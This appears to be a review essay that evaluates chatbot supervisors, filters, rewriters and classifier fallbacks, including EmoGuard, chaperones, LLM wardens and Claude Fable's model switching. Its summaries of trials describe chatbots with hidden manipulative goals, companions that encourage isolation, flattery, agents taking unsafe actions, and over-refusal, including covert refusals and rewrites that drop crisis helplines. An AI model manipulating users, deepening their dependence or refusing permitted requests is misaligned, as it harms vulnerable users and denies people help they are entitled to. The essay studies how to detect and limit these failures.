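| Delusion | 91.7% | 94.8% |
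| Psychosis | 47.9% | 39.6% |

These rates are poor estimates of what happens to real users. An increase of even one point counts, and another agent deliberately steered the conversations towards sensitive subjects. The study had no comparison group of simulated patients who had talked to a harmless partner, so part of the increase may come from the method. The depression questionnaire, PHQ-9, covers symptoms over the past two weeks, so a real patient's answers should hardly change after ten rounds of chat, but a language model that has just processed a bleak conversation may well give bleaker answers.

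The test of EmoGuard used two risky combinations of character and style, and counted only rises of at least five points on PHQ-9's 27-point scale, a change clinicians consider meaningful. With EmoGuard, the rate of such rises fell from 9.4% to zero for Alex Volkov, a domineering chief executive, and from 4.2% to zero for the character Possessive Demon.

Elsewhere, the same paper gives the rates for these two combinations without EmoGuard as 29.2% and 8.3%. The two sets of baselines differ by a factor of two or three, so the fall to zero is weak evidence of EmoGuard's effect. The main evaluation was also small, with 24 conversations per combination, so a rate of 4.2% represents one conversation.

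Another problem is that language models simulated the patients, answered the questionnaires and produced the psychologist's analysis used to improve EmoGuard. If the advice makes a character sound kinder, a model scoring the transcript will probably register an improvement, but a depressed person might not feel any better.

### The Critical Analysis Filter

A chatbot is easier to supervise when its job has clear limits. *Prompt Engineering an Informational Chatbot for Education on Mental Health* (Waaler, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPT-4 chatbot that teaches people about schizophrenia using a patient organisation's manual. Long conversations can draw such a chatbot into other roles, like therapist or diet adviser, so a team of agents called the Critical Analysis Filter checks each reply.

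Three judges running on GPT-3.5, a relatively cheap model, check the reply. One compares it with the passage it cites, another looks for claims without a source, and the third checks the tone and whether the chatbot has stayed in its role. If any of them flags a problem, judges running on GPT-4 check the reply again and explain their verdicts. The chatbot receives these explanations as feedback to help it avoid repeating the mistake. If the GPT-4 judges reject the reply outright, another agent also edits it.

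The researchers first led the chatbot off course themselves, towards advice on activism, social skills or diet. From each of the three starting points, a language model continued the conversation three times, each time asking four further questions to tempt the chatbot, which produced 36 replies. Three people scored the replies from 0 to 4. With the filter on, 29 of the 36 replies (81%) scored at least 3, compared with 3 replies (8%) with it off. The abstract gives the pass mark as 2, which would change the counts to 30 and 8.

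Even with the filter, at least one reply scored 0 in five of the nine conversations, and in two of these it was the last reply. A reply that goes beyond the manual can still earn full marks if the chatbot admits this and tells the user to check the advice. This is sensible for an educational chatbot, but the score measures how well the chatbot follows its rules, not what a patient learns or does.

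On ten ordinary questions about schizophrenia, the filter flagged two replies, and most of the raters agreed both times. That is encouraging, but ten questions are too few to estimate a false positive rate. The large improvement in compliance also may not carry over to companion chatbots, because a judge can check a claim against a manual but has no manual for deciding when a friendship with a chatbot has gone too far.

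### Chaperones that read the whole conversation

Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need*, describe a "chaperone" that tries to detect a parasocial relationship, a one-sided attachment to someone or something that can't return it. After every message from the user or the chatbot, Claude Opus 4.1 evaluates the whole conversation so far five times, because a language model's answers vary. In their preferred version, the system blocks the conversation only if all five evaluations detect such a relationship.

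The researchers had Claude write 30 conversations of 20 messages each. Ten were parasocial, ten were sycophantic (the chatbot flattered the user or agreed too readily) but not parasocial, and ten were neither.

| Votes needed to block | Parasocial, blocked | Sycophantic, wrongly blocked | Neither, wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
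| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In the middle row, false alarms build up over a conversation, as they do when a classifier scores every token. Only 14 of the 200 messages in the sycophantic conversations (7%) got three or more positive votes, but they were enough to block six of the ten conversations.

The perfect score in the top row is limited evidence of the chaperone's ability, because Claude both wrote and judged the conversations, and the parasocial ones were obvious almost immediately. The chaperone blocked them after an average of 2.2 messages, and in one of them the user began by telling the chatbot it was the only source they still trusted. Attachment to a real companion chatbot may take weeks to develop, which would make it much harder to detect.

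The design also uses about ten times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot. Stopping at the first negative vote would use fewer tokens without changing the result, since a unanimous verdict is then impossible. Rath and colleagues propose rephrasing a flagged reply as an alternative to ending the conversation, but did not test this.

### Trials with real users

By 2026, researchers had begun to test supervisory agents on people. In three experiments, participants talked to a chatbot that tried to influence them, and some received warnings.

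| System | Participants | Outcome | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM warden | 120 | Chose what the manipulative chatbot wanted | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| AI Watchdog | 150, in five groups | Followed manipulative suggestions | 71.7% | 53.7% in the best group |
| DISARM | 488 | Shift in belief towards the chatbot's goal | (baseline) | 78% smaller |

The "warden" in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of the three to the supervisory agents described above. It is an ordinary language model that reads the conversation after each turn and either sends the user private advice or sends nothing, but it can't block anything. Participants in the study decided which candidate to hire, whether to give a coding assistant access to their files, which strategy to present to a board, and where to invest. In two of the four tasks, the chatbot had a hidden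 goal, such as selling a fund with high fees.

The warden also made people more suspicious of honest chatbots. In the tasks without a hidden goal, the share of participants who made the appropriate decision fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the investment task, for example, the warden sometimes presented sound advice about expected returns as manipulation. If a manipulated decision and a good decision lost to a false alarm are equally bad, the warden breaks even when:

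share of manipulative chatbots × 35.0 = share of honest chatbots × 8.6

This happens when about 20% of chatbots are manipulative. If fewer are, the warden does more harm than good by this measure. But the two errors are rarely equally bad. In the file task, wary users usually offered the honest assistant narrower access or pasted in the text it needed, which was only a small inconvenience.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of warning users about manipulation by a chatbot. Participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that, at fixed points, flattered them, favoured a brand or claimed human memories. A classifier checked each turn, and an animated dog barked when the classifier detected manipulation. A short prompt that users could dismiss reduced how often they followed the manipulative suggestions. When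 users had to write a response before continuing, they followed the suggestions 63.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate with no warning. Briefing people beforehand didn't significantly help either.

The dismissible warnings changed people's decisions without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages themselves, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. For companion chatbots, a brief interruption from a supervisor at the right moment may therefore be enough, even if it doesn't convince the user that the relationship is unhealthy.

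*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relative effect, but its system, DISARM, had direct access to the manipulative chatbot's tactics. The chatbot planned them before each reply, and the interface used the plan to label them for the user, so no detection was needed. The researchers had tried a language-model detector and abandoned it. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), two of the researchers labelling the same replies reached only 0.35 to 0.49 with each other, and the detector reached 0.01 to 0.11 with them. DISARM's result therefore shows roughly what warnings could achieve if detection were perfect. Participants also saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, which may account for part of the effect.

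Detection was much easier in the Watchdog study, where human coders agreed well about which messages were manipulative. The researchers had scripted fairly plain examples, such as a chatbot that says it remembers the smell of bread. Smith and colleagues deliberately made their chatbot subtle. A companion that gradually loses interest in the user's friends would be harder to catch than one that says it misses her.

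These trials also give a reason to distrust simulated users. Wachowiak and colleagues repeated their four tasks with language models in place of people and found that no single model predicted human decisions well, because each model's choices were too uniform. EmoGuard's simulated patients all ran on one model. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) analysed 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and likewise warns that simulated tests may misjudge safety. Real users often expressed risk indirectly and in idiosyncratic ways.

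Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, has by far the most experience with real conversations. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* reports that the company's coaching chatbot had 352,649 conversations in about ten months. The supervising model checks each client's message while the coach is composing its reply, so it looks mainly for danger to the client, not for bad coaching. Clinicians who reviewed conversations found that it had sent people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily. The company adjusted the thresholds and reports fewer such interruptions with no loss of detection, but it gives no error rates and had no control group. Three of the paper's five authors work for the company.

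The reviewers also found that the coach tended to take the client's side in quarrels with other people, partly because its memory let it absorb the client's version of events over many turns. The company had to shorten the history the coach could use. A supervisor with a long memory might have the same problem. After reading one person's account of her friends for weeks, it could come to accept that they are not worth seeing.

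### The lonely user's message under supervision

Suppose the lonely user writes, "I cancelled on my friends again. You understand me better," and her companion answers, "They never really listened to you. Stay in with me tonight." What happens next depends on whether the supervisory agent warns the user or advises the chatbot.

SHIELD should recognise that the reply reinforces her isolation and add a warning. In its test, however, it missed about two in five inappropriate replies. If the companion had instead asked what the plans were, SHIELD should not have added a warning, because her message alone is not the problem.

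EmoGuard wouldn't step in until the third turn. Its Thought Refiner might then question her assumption that friends who are harder to talk to understand her less, and its Dialog Guide might suggest asking what made the evening feel difficult. She wouldn't see a warning, but the companion would seem more curious about her friends.

A chaperone also judges what users write, so it could react to her first message. "You understand me better" is milder than the opening message that got a unanimous vote in the experiment, so the five votes would probably be split. Under the unanimity rule, the conversation would then continue to the companion's reply, which is much more likely to get all five votes. Grow Therapy's monitor would probably find no immediate danger in her message and might do nothing or begin with a check-in.

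None of these systems, as tested, could count cancellations that she had mentioned only in earlier sessions. A supervisor would need a record kept between sessions, which raises questions of privacy. With that record, it might do nothing the first time she cancelled, advise the companion to encourage her to see her friends after the third time in a month, and speak to her directly if she began to avoid people altogether.

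*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots, simulates dependence in similar stages. The simulated user first asks the chatbot to make minor decisions, then claims that it gives better guidance than the people in their life, and finally struggles to decide anything without it. The lonely user's second sentence resembles the middle stage, but one sentence is weak evidence that she has reached it.

A supervisor that suddenly stops the conversation could cause the distress it was meant to prevent if the user already depends on the companion chatbot. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on such chatbots, one user describes having a panic attack when they found the site unavailable.

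### Evidence on relational harm

A response in stages makes sense only if patterns of dependence are related to harm. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, using chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They distinguished overreliance, which is how a person uses the chatbot, from the relational harm that may result. Someone may, for example, turn to a chatbot for comfort every evening without becoming more isolated or distressed.

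Removing transcripts that consisted only of fictional roleplay left 114 conversations. At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of these conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Observable harm appeared in 10.5% of the conversations. No single behaviour reliably indicated harm, and the significance of each behaviour depended on context, such as distress or a lack of other support. Open language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one configuration, although some behaviours came from so few users that the result may not generalise.

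These figures suggest that a supervisor should not warn the user in every conversation that shows a sign of overreliance. It would issue warnings in about 72 of the 114 conversations, at most 12 of which involved observable harm. Even if it detected overreliance perfectly, at least five in six warnings would go to people with no visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend acting on recurring and combined patterns, and responding more strongly as the patterns build up.

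The data don't show that the companions caused the harm. People who are already isolated may be more likely to rely on a companion, and those who agree to donate their chats may differ from other users. Half of the 63 participants with usable dates had chat histories spanning about a tenth of a day or less, so the study provides little evidence about how dependence develops over months. The study included only adults. A transcript also can't show whether someone has stopped answering friends' calls unless they mention it.

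The trials of wardens and warnings measured decisions or beliefs at the end of short tasks, with people who had no attachment to the chatbot. A lonely user may resent a warning about a companion she loves, or move to an app without a supervisor. To find out whether supervision helps such users, researchers would have to randomly assign them to supervised and unsupervised versions of a companion app for several weeks or months, then measure loneliness, time spent with other people and how many left the app.

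Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose 10.5% of users in the unsupervised group experienced harm and a supervisor halved that rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 410 people

Here p₁ is 0.105 and p₂ is 0.0525. The total is about 820 participants before allowing for dropouts, which is more than in any of the three warning trials.

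## Blocking a reply compared with rewriting it

A warning leaves the harmful reply on the screen, and advice to the chatbot improves only the replies that follow. A system has to block or rewrite a harmful reply to keep it from the user. Blocking is simpler, but it throws away anything useful in the reply, and users tend to dislike it. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people evaluated 3,840 pairs of questions and replies. Partial answers, which gave general information without usable details, cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Users' actual motives for asking made almost no difference.

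A rewriter is meant to turn a flagged reply into a partial answer of this kind. The most detailed comparison with blocking is by Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

### Filtering the message, the reply or both

The team scored each system by what finally reached the user:

Usefulness = harmless, relevant replies shown ÷ all messages

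Harmful Exposure = harmful replies shown ÷ all messages

A hard block counts towards neither. A reply is relevant if it at least partly addresses the message, so a refusal can be relevant if it refers to what the user asked, but a stock "I can't assist with that" is not.

Trained annotators wrote 1,250 English messages about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, and GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each one. People labelled the messages and replies separately, and judged 618 messages harmful but only 46 replies, because the models had declined or safely handled most of the harmful requests. The filter was Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's commercial classifier.

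| Filter checks | Usefulness | Harmful Exposure | All hard blocks | Hard blocks on harmless messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.00% | 3.68% | 0% | 0% |
| Message only | 47.84% | 1.28% | 49.76% | 3.28% |
| Reply only | 85.68% | 2.40% | 9.60% | 2.08% |
| Both | 45.84% | 0.96% | 52.08% | 5.20% |

All figures are shares of the 1,250 messages. A filter that can only block replies never raises Usefulness, so at best it lowers exposure without losing too many good ones.

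The very low Usefulness score for checking messages exaggerates the damage. People had labelled 581 of the 622 messages that the message filter blocked as harmful. Without the filter, most of those users would have received a refusal with an explanation, which counts as useful, instead of a stock message, which doesn't. The difference is much smaller on harmless messages, of which the message filter blocked 41 and the reply filter 26.

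The best place for the check depends on how much exposure a provider will tolerate. If the limit is 2.40% or higher, checking only the reply is the most useful of the three options. Between 1.28% and 2.40%, that option no longer qualifies, and checking only the message is best. Between 0.96% and 1.28%, only checking both qualifies, and none of the three meets a limit below 0.96%. These figures come from a test deliberately filled with harmful messages, so a provider would have to work out its own from its own traffic.

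Compared with no filter, the reply filter loses 104 useful replies and stops 16 harmful ones, or about 6.5 useful replies for each harmful one. Filtering the message instead loses another 473 useful replies and stops 14 more harmful ones, or about 34 for each. That loss might be acceptable to prevent help with weapons, but probably not to keep a description of violence out of a history lesson.

The second kind of harm is common in this test. One annotator wrote a neutral sentence saying that the thumbscrew was an early modern instrument of torture. GPT-4's reply confirmed this and explained how the device crushed the victim's fingers, and the labellers rated the reply as moderately violent. The annotator's message gave no reason to block it, so only a check on the reply could have caught the harm. Only 7 of the 46 harmful replies received the highest severity rating.

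On ordinary traffic, the choice between checking the user's message and checking the chatbot's reply affects very few people. Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 real messages from two days of use. Dropping the message check and keeping the reply check would have meant about 52 fewer hard blocks and about two more harmful replies. These counts rely on labels from an automatic grader because privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the conversations.

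### Rewriting what the filter flags

Hu and colleagues then kept the reply filter and replaced its hard block with a rewriting stage, which works as follows:

1. The filter checks the finished reply. If it finds nothing, the user sees the reply unchanged.
2. If the filter flags the reply, one activation probe decides whether the user's message calls for a new answer or a refusal. Other probes identify the subject, which determines the rewriter's instructions.
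3. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, writes the new answer or a refusal that fits the message.
4. The same filter checks the new text. If it flags the text again, the user gets a hard block, and there is no second attempt.

Usefulness rose from 85.68% to 95.04%, and hard blocks fell from 120 messages (9.60%) to 3 (0.24%). People reviewed the 117 new replies that users would have seen and judged them all safe and relevant.

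Harmful Exposure stayed at 2.40% when rewriting replaced blocking. The same 30 harmful replies got through both times because the filter never flagged them, so the rewriter never received them. A better rewriter cannot correct replies that its filter misses. Azure's filter would probably also miss the companion encouraging the lonely user to stay at home, because the filter checks only for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm.

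One possible remedy, which the study did not test, is to let the message filter trigger the rewriter as well. Of the 30 harmful replies that the reply filter missed, 18 answered messages that the message filter had flagged. The rewriter might then have repaired those 18, but it would have had to process about half of all the replies in the test.

Most of the replies the rewriter changed were good answers that the filter had flagged by mistake. Of the 120 flagged replies, only 16 were harmful, a precision of 13%. Most of the gain in Usefulness came from replacing the other 104 with acceptable versions. A more precise filter would have let users read the original answers.

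The evidence that rewriting makes harmful replies safe therefore rests on at most 16 cases. A rewriter that failed one time in six would still have about a 5% chance of handling all 16 correctly. Hu and colleagues caution that equal exposure in one test does not prove that rewriting is as safe as blocking.

The researchers repeated the comparison on 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection, to see whether the pattern held elsewhere. GPT-5 wrote the replies, a different classifier filtered them, and language models graded the results.

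| ToxicChat | Usefulness | Harmful Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 95.79% | 1.33% |
| Message only | 84.31% | 0.28% |
| Reply only | 92.55% | 0.62% |
| Both | 83.20% | 0.19% |
| Reply only, with rewriting | 95.99% | 0.62% |

The order was the same. Rewriting cut hard blocks from 4.07% to 0.50%, and the same 35 harmful replies got through with or without rewriting. About half the prompts were in the filter's training data, but the order also held on the other half.

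Both tests used single messages in English, so they did not measure harm that builds up over a conversation. The hand-written prompts in the first test may differ from what people really ask. The basic finding is credible for ordinary chat because it held for two different filters and two sets of prompts, but the exact percentages will vary between services.

### How much of the answer survives

This system often replaces a flagged reply with a refusal instead of rewriting it. In the Microsoft test, the probes sent only 37 of the 120 flagged replies for a new answer, and the other 83 became refusals. At most 16 of the flagged replies were harmful, so at least 67 of the refusals replaced harmless answers. A refusal still counted as useful if it mentioned the subject and suggested an alternative.

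In one case, a user wrote that Hindus were less successful because they were not intelligent. The chatbot called this a harmful stereotype, said that no credible evidence supported it, and attributed differences between groups to education, discrimination and economic opportunity. The rewriter replaced this reply with a short statement that the request violated a policy against promoting stereotypes, and suggested "evidence-based discussions" instead, although the chatbot had already begun one. Both versions received the top score for relevance.

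Rewritten answers can also leave out what the user asked for. When a user asked about dating apps for people with particular sexual tastes, the original answer listed apps and gave advice on choosing between them. The rewritten answer named no apps and used the phrases "alternative lifestyles" and "community-based experiences", although it kept the advice about meeting in public and checking identities. Human reviewers labelled it safe and relevant. In a sample of 109 outputs, rewritten answers averaged 248 words, compared with 382 for the originals. Refusals averaged 61 words, compared with 326 for the answers they replaced.

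The way the researchers tuned the rewriter probably contributes to this. For the ToxicChat version, a program repeatedly revised the rewriter's instructions to obtain the highest reward:

reward = 0.6 × passing the filter + 0.3 × relevance + 0.1 × harmlessness

Passing the filter counts for twice as much as relevance and six times as much as an independent judgement of harm. The easiest way to pass is often to drop the words that triggered the filter, whether or not they were harmful.

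The program also heavily penalised covert refusals, which look like answers but decline the request. Even so, a language model that reviewed the ToxicChat results classed 31 of 146 supposed answers as covert refusals. A version without the probes, which tried to answer everything, produced 106 covert refusals in 230 replies. This version still scored slightly higher on Usefulness, so the score is a poor guide to how much of an answer remains.

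Most seriously, rewriting can remove help for people at risk. Hu and colleagues found replies related to self-harm in which the original gave a hotline or other crisis resource and the rewritten version did not. Their records don't show how often this happened. Neither of the two main measures detects the omission, because a sympathetic reply without a telephone number is still harmless and relevant.

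A static filter could prevent much of this. If the original reply contains a helpline number and the new one doesn't, the program can add an approved sentence with the number. It should do this after both the rewriting and the last check, in case the filter reacts to the word "suicide" in the service's name.

Another option is to let the chatbot revise its own reply. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) compared three ways of repairing 426 replies that had scored below 7 out of 10 on a scale covering eight qualities, including safety, privacy and reliability. Each method had up to three attempts. A language model separately rated the replies' usefulness, giving the originals an average of 4.70 out of 5.

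| Method of repair | Replies that passed | Usefulness rating (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The same model tries again without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| A separate safety-tuned model rewrites the reply | 96.9% | 3.65 |
| The same model revises the reply with feedback | 60.3% | 4.78 |

The separate rewriter's replies nearly always reached the evaluator's required score but were 22.3% less useful. The original model's replies stayed useful but often fell short of that score. The three researchers tested their own system, and the same evaluator both guided the revisions and judged them. Most of the original replies fell short on qualities such as citing sources or including different perspectives, and few failed on safety, so the experiment is better evidence about the loss of useful content than about preventing harm.

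### Rewriting refusals for teenagers

A harmless refusal can also be a poor reply. *CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a teenager who asks about self-harm or drugs and gets "I cannot answer that" may lose a chance to get help. Its system therefore rewrites bare refusals as well as unsafe replies, and leaves all other replies unchanged.

A small classifier first assigns the teenager's message to one of five subjects: sex and personal boundaries, abusive language, self-harm and distress, risky or illegal behaviour, and drugs and alcohol. It chooses the correct subject about 85% of the time. The chatbot then answers, and two further checks look for unsafe content and for refusals. If either check flags the answer, the rewriter revises it using that subject's rules on what to remove and add. For self-harm, for example, it removes methods and doses, acknowledges the teenager's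 distress and encourages them to seek support.

An and colleagues gave four open models 513 prompts, most of them from two collections of child-safety tests. Of the 2,052 replies, 262 were unsafe or were refusals, and about nine in ten of those were refusals. CR4T turned 177 of the 262 (68%) into replies that were neither unsafe nor refusals. They also tried rewriting every reply.

| Method | Unsafe replies | Refusals |
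|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 25 | 239 |
| Rewriting every reply | 15 | 187 |
| Rewriting only unsafe replies and refusals | 8 | 77 |

Rewriting everything did worse because the system could spoil good answers. Refusals rose from 89 to 127 with Llama 3.1 and from 2 to 31 with GPT-OSS-20B, though they fell from 95 to 5 with Qwen 2.5. Each chatbot's own model apparently did the rewriting, so a model that tends to refuse will also tend to write refusals when asked to revise. Selective rewriting had the same weakness on a smaller scale, repairing 95 of Qwen's 99 problem replies but only 31 of Llama's 91. A provider with a cautious chatbot would probably do better with a different model as the rewriter.

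Part of selective rewriting's advantage comes from how the comparison was set up. The method leaves unchanged the 1,790 replies that passed the first checks, which the evaluation had already classed as acceptable. An and colleagues acknowledge that Llama Guard, the safety classifier in the study, was not designed for teenagers. If it missed something unsuitable for a 14-year-old, the rewriter would not correct it and the results would not show it.

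Two language models rated the 262 problem replies before and after rewriting. On a five-point scale, constructive guidance rose from 3.65 to 4.09 and informational value from 3.54 to 3.93. The gain in guidance was largest for self-harm, where CR4T repaired 21 of 29 replies. No teenagers took part, and the scoring counts every refusal as a failure, although some requests should be refused. The results give good reason to leave acceptable replies alone, but they don't show that a distressed teenager would respond better to the rewritten replies.

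### A health coach that revises its messages

Rewriting should be easier when a chatbot has one job and its developers can list the likely mistakes. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) describe an exercise app with a coaching chatbot based on GPT-4o. After interviewing four experts, they defined five kinds of harmful message: those that risk injury or overexertion, encourage disordered eating, mishandle mental-health problems, reinforce guilt as a motive, or give inaccurate advice or advice outside the coach's role.

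Five classifiers, one for each kind of problem, check every message from the coach and give reasons for their verdicts. If any classifier flags a message, a language model rewrites it using those reasons and the conversation. The model therefore has an explanation of what is wrong with the particular message, which Azure's filter cannot provide.

The researchers tested the rewriter ten times on each of two sets of harmful examples. In the larger set, which they had used to tune the classifiers, the classifiers still flagged an average of 1.15% of the messages after revision. In the smaller set, created by ten outside researchers, the average was 0.18%. Because that set had fewer than 60 harmful messages, 0.18% corresponds to a single failure across the ten runs.

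These are very good results, but the same classifiers that triggered the revisions also assessed the revised messages. The test therefore shows that the rewriter can produce messages that pass the classifiers, not that an expert would call those messages safe. The classifiers' misses also matter more than the rewriter's failures. On the smaller set, after the researchers had corrected seven wrong labels, the classifiers caught 97% of harmful messages. Out of 100 harmful messages, about three would reach the user because the classifiers missed them, and fewer than 0.2 because the revision failed.

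The classifiers also flagged some safe messages. Their precision on the corrected set was about 90%, but at least half of the examples in that set were harmful. Harmful messages should be much rarer in ordinary coaching, so most revisions there would probably alter safe messages. This does little damage if the revised messages are as good as the originals, but the test did not measure that.

### What rewriting costs in time

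Hu and colleagues tested eleven versions of their rewriting system, which scored about the same on safety and usefulness but differed greatly in speed. When language models chose the route and Qwen3-4B wrote the reply, the two steps took 13.8 seconds on average, nearly all of it for routing. When probes chose the route instead, the two steps took 0.47 seconds, including 0.06 for routing. Keeping the probes but replacing Qwen3-4B with GPT-5 raised the total to 17.7 seconds, and the replies were no better by the study's measures.

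The fast version adds an average of 0.045 seconds per message because the system rewrites only flagged replies, but users wait longer when a reply is rewritten. In a test on ToxicChat, which used different prompts and computers, one rewrite in ten took 3.9 seconds or longer.

The timings also leave out the original reply and both checks. A call to Azure's filter took about 1 to 2 seconds on average, mostly because of the network, so the second check may take longer than the rewrite. A provider that hosts its filter with the chatbot could avoid most of this delay.

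Waiting for the original reply is harder to avoid. A system that may rewrite a reply has to finish it before showing any of it, so it can't stream the reply to the user. The average reply in *SentGuard*'s timing test had 160 tokens. At 40 tokens a second, the user would wait four seconds before seeing any text, although the check itself takes only 0.036 seconds.

Checking each sentence while the model writes the next one avoids most of this wait. At ordinary speeds, SentGuard's 16 checks add no more delay than a single check at the end. If the model had to pause for each check, the checks would add 0.58 seconds. But Lenin, Sangameswaran and S point out in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) that judging unfinished text adds two kinds of error. The checker can stop a reply that would have remained safe, or stop a harmful one only after the user has read the harmful part.

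A rewriter that acts mid-stream can't take back text the user has already read. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) describes a way for the model to do the rewriting itself. The system keeps the acceptable part of the reply, adds a short instruction to repair the rest, and has the model continue from there. The user notices only a brief pause. This works only if the problem is in text that hasn't been shown yet. For a similar reason, AWS doesn't offer masking of personal details in the mode that shows text before checking it.

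### When the chatbot has already acted

Rewriting a reply comes too late if the chatbot is also an agent and has already sent an e-mail or deleted a file. It could even make matters worse, because a reply that leaves out the action would hide it from the user. The control has to check such actions before they happen.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) applies rewriting to an agent's actions. When a guard flags a proposed tool call, the agent receives the objection and must either refuse the task or propose a different action, which the guard also checks. For example, an agent that was about to e-mail a whole customer file could instead send only the two lines its user needs.

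Verma and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on 400 tasks with four models. Without a guard, the agents carried out unsafe actions in 10.6% of runs. Checking each action beforehand reduced this to 7.7%, and letting the agent revise its plan after an objection reduced it to 7.1%. The second reduction is small enough to be due to chance. About two-thirds of the unsafe actions still took place, so revising a plan helps only when the guard detects a bad one.

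### The nurse's question in a rewriter

Suppose the nurse asks at what dose a common painkiller becomes dangerous, and the chatbot gives a good answer with the maximum daily dose, the amount at which poisoning becomes likely, the early symptoms and the number of a poison centre. In a system like the one Hu and colleagues tested, she could receive any of four replies:

| Invented outcome | What the nurse reads |
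|---|---|
| The filter passes the reply | The full answer |
| The rewriter writes a new answer | "Taking more than the label allows can cause serious harm. A pharmacist can advise you." |
| The rewriter writes a refusal | "I can't discuss overdoses, but I can explain how to store medicines safely." |
| The filter flags the new text too | The standard message |

The first outcome is the best for her, and it depends on the filter, not the rewriter. Lenin and colleagues give a nurse asking about overdose thresholds as an example of a legitimate user whom guards tend to interrupt. They also found that a guard can learn to judge the question instead of the reply. When they tested an early version of their own guard on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. Such a guard might flag her question even if the chatbot had answered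 it carefully.

The second and third replies would both count as useful if a reviewer found them relevant, but neither answers her question. The second does send her to someone who can answer it. If a person planning an overdose had asked the same question, removing the dangerous amount from the reply might have protected them, but removing the poison centre's number could have kept them from getting help.

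A better rewrite would keep the maximum daily dose, the symptoms and the telephone number, and leave out only the amount at which poisoning becomes likely. A safe completion aims for much the same reply, but the chatbot writes it that way from the start. The nurse could then ask for the missing figure and explain why she needs it, but only if the reply indicates that something was left out.

CR4T would be stricter, because its rule for self-harm removes doses altogether. That precaution is sensible for a 14-year-old but not for a nurse, so a service used by both would need to know which of them is asking. If the chatbot had refused to answer the nurse, CR4T would help her more, because it would try to replace the refusal with advice, whereas Hu and colleagues' system would normally pass it as harmless.

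## Safety systems in public chatbots

A public chatbot serves nurses, programmers and criminals, so its provider needs controls that work for all of them. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, and its current successor, Claude Fable 5.2, the main control is the fallback, in which a less capable model answers a flagged request. Each Fable model has a counterpart called Mythos, which has identical weights but looser safeguards and is open only to organisations that Anthropic has approved. The public therefore gets Anthropic's strongest model with classifiers around it, and the safety of this arrangement depends largely on how well those classifiers work.

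### How Claude Fable handles a flagged request

Suppose a programmer asks Fable to check whether an intruder could break into her company's website. Security professionals call this penetration testing, and attackers need the same skills.

In Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1, classifiers check a user's request before the model answers. According to the company's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they review everything the model reads, including files, web search results, material from connected services and its memory of earlier conversations. A security report that turns up in a search could therefore trigger a flag, even though the user didn't write it. The classifiers also check what the model writes, so they may stop a reply that has already begun.

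Anthropic has described the classifiers in more detail for Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that an activation probe checks every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the input and the output. Cunningham and colleagues had tested the same kind of cascade, and Fable's classifiers probably work similarly.

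Four subjects can trigger Fable's new classifiers:

- Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing malware or code that exploits a software flaw.
- Biology and chemistry that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology, toxicology and drug design.
- Distillation, which means collecting Claude's outputs to train a competing model.
- A narrow range of work on developing frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips. At launch this control limited Fable without telling the user, a policy that Anthropic dropped a day later, as Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported.

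The programmer's request falls under the first. Claude runs it again on an Opus model in the same conversation, shows a notice that the model has changed, and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until she switches back. Her original request will still be in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing it before switching. She can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flag pauses the conversation and she decides what to do next. Opus has its own safeguards, and if they also flag the request, she gets no answer.

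Developers who build their own products on Claude have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a stop reason with the HTTP status code 200, which normally means success. A program that checks only the status code could treat the refusal as an ordinary reply.

The safeguards differ between models because Anthropic tries to match them to what each model can do. The table combines the launch arrangements for Fable 5 with those in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

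| Flagged subject | Fable 5 at launch | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 4.8 answers | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Frontier model development | Hidden limits, which Anthropic replaced within days with a fallback to Opus 4.8 | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
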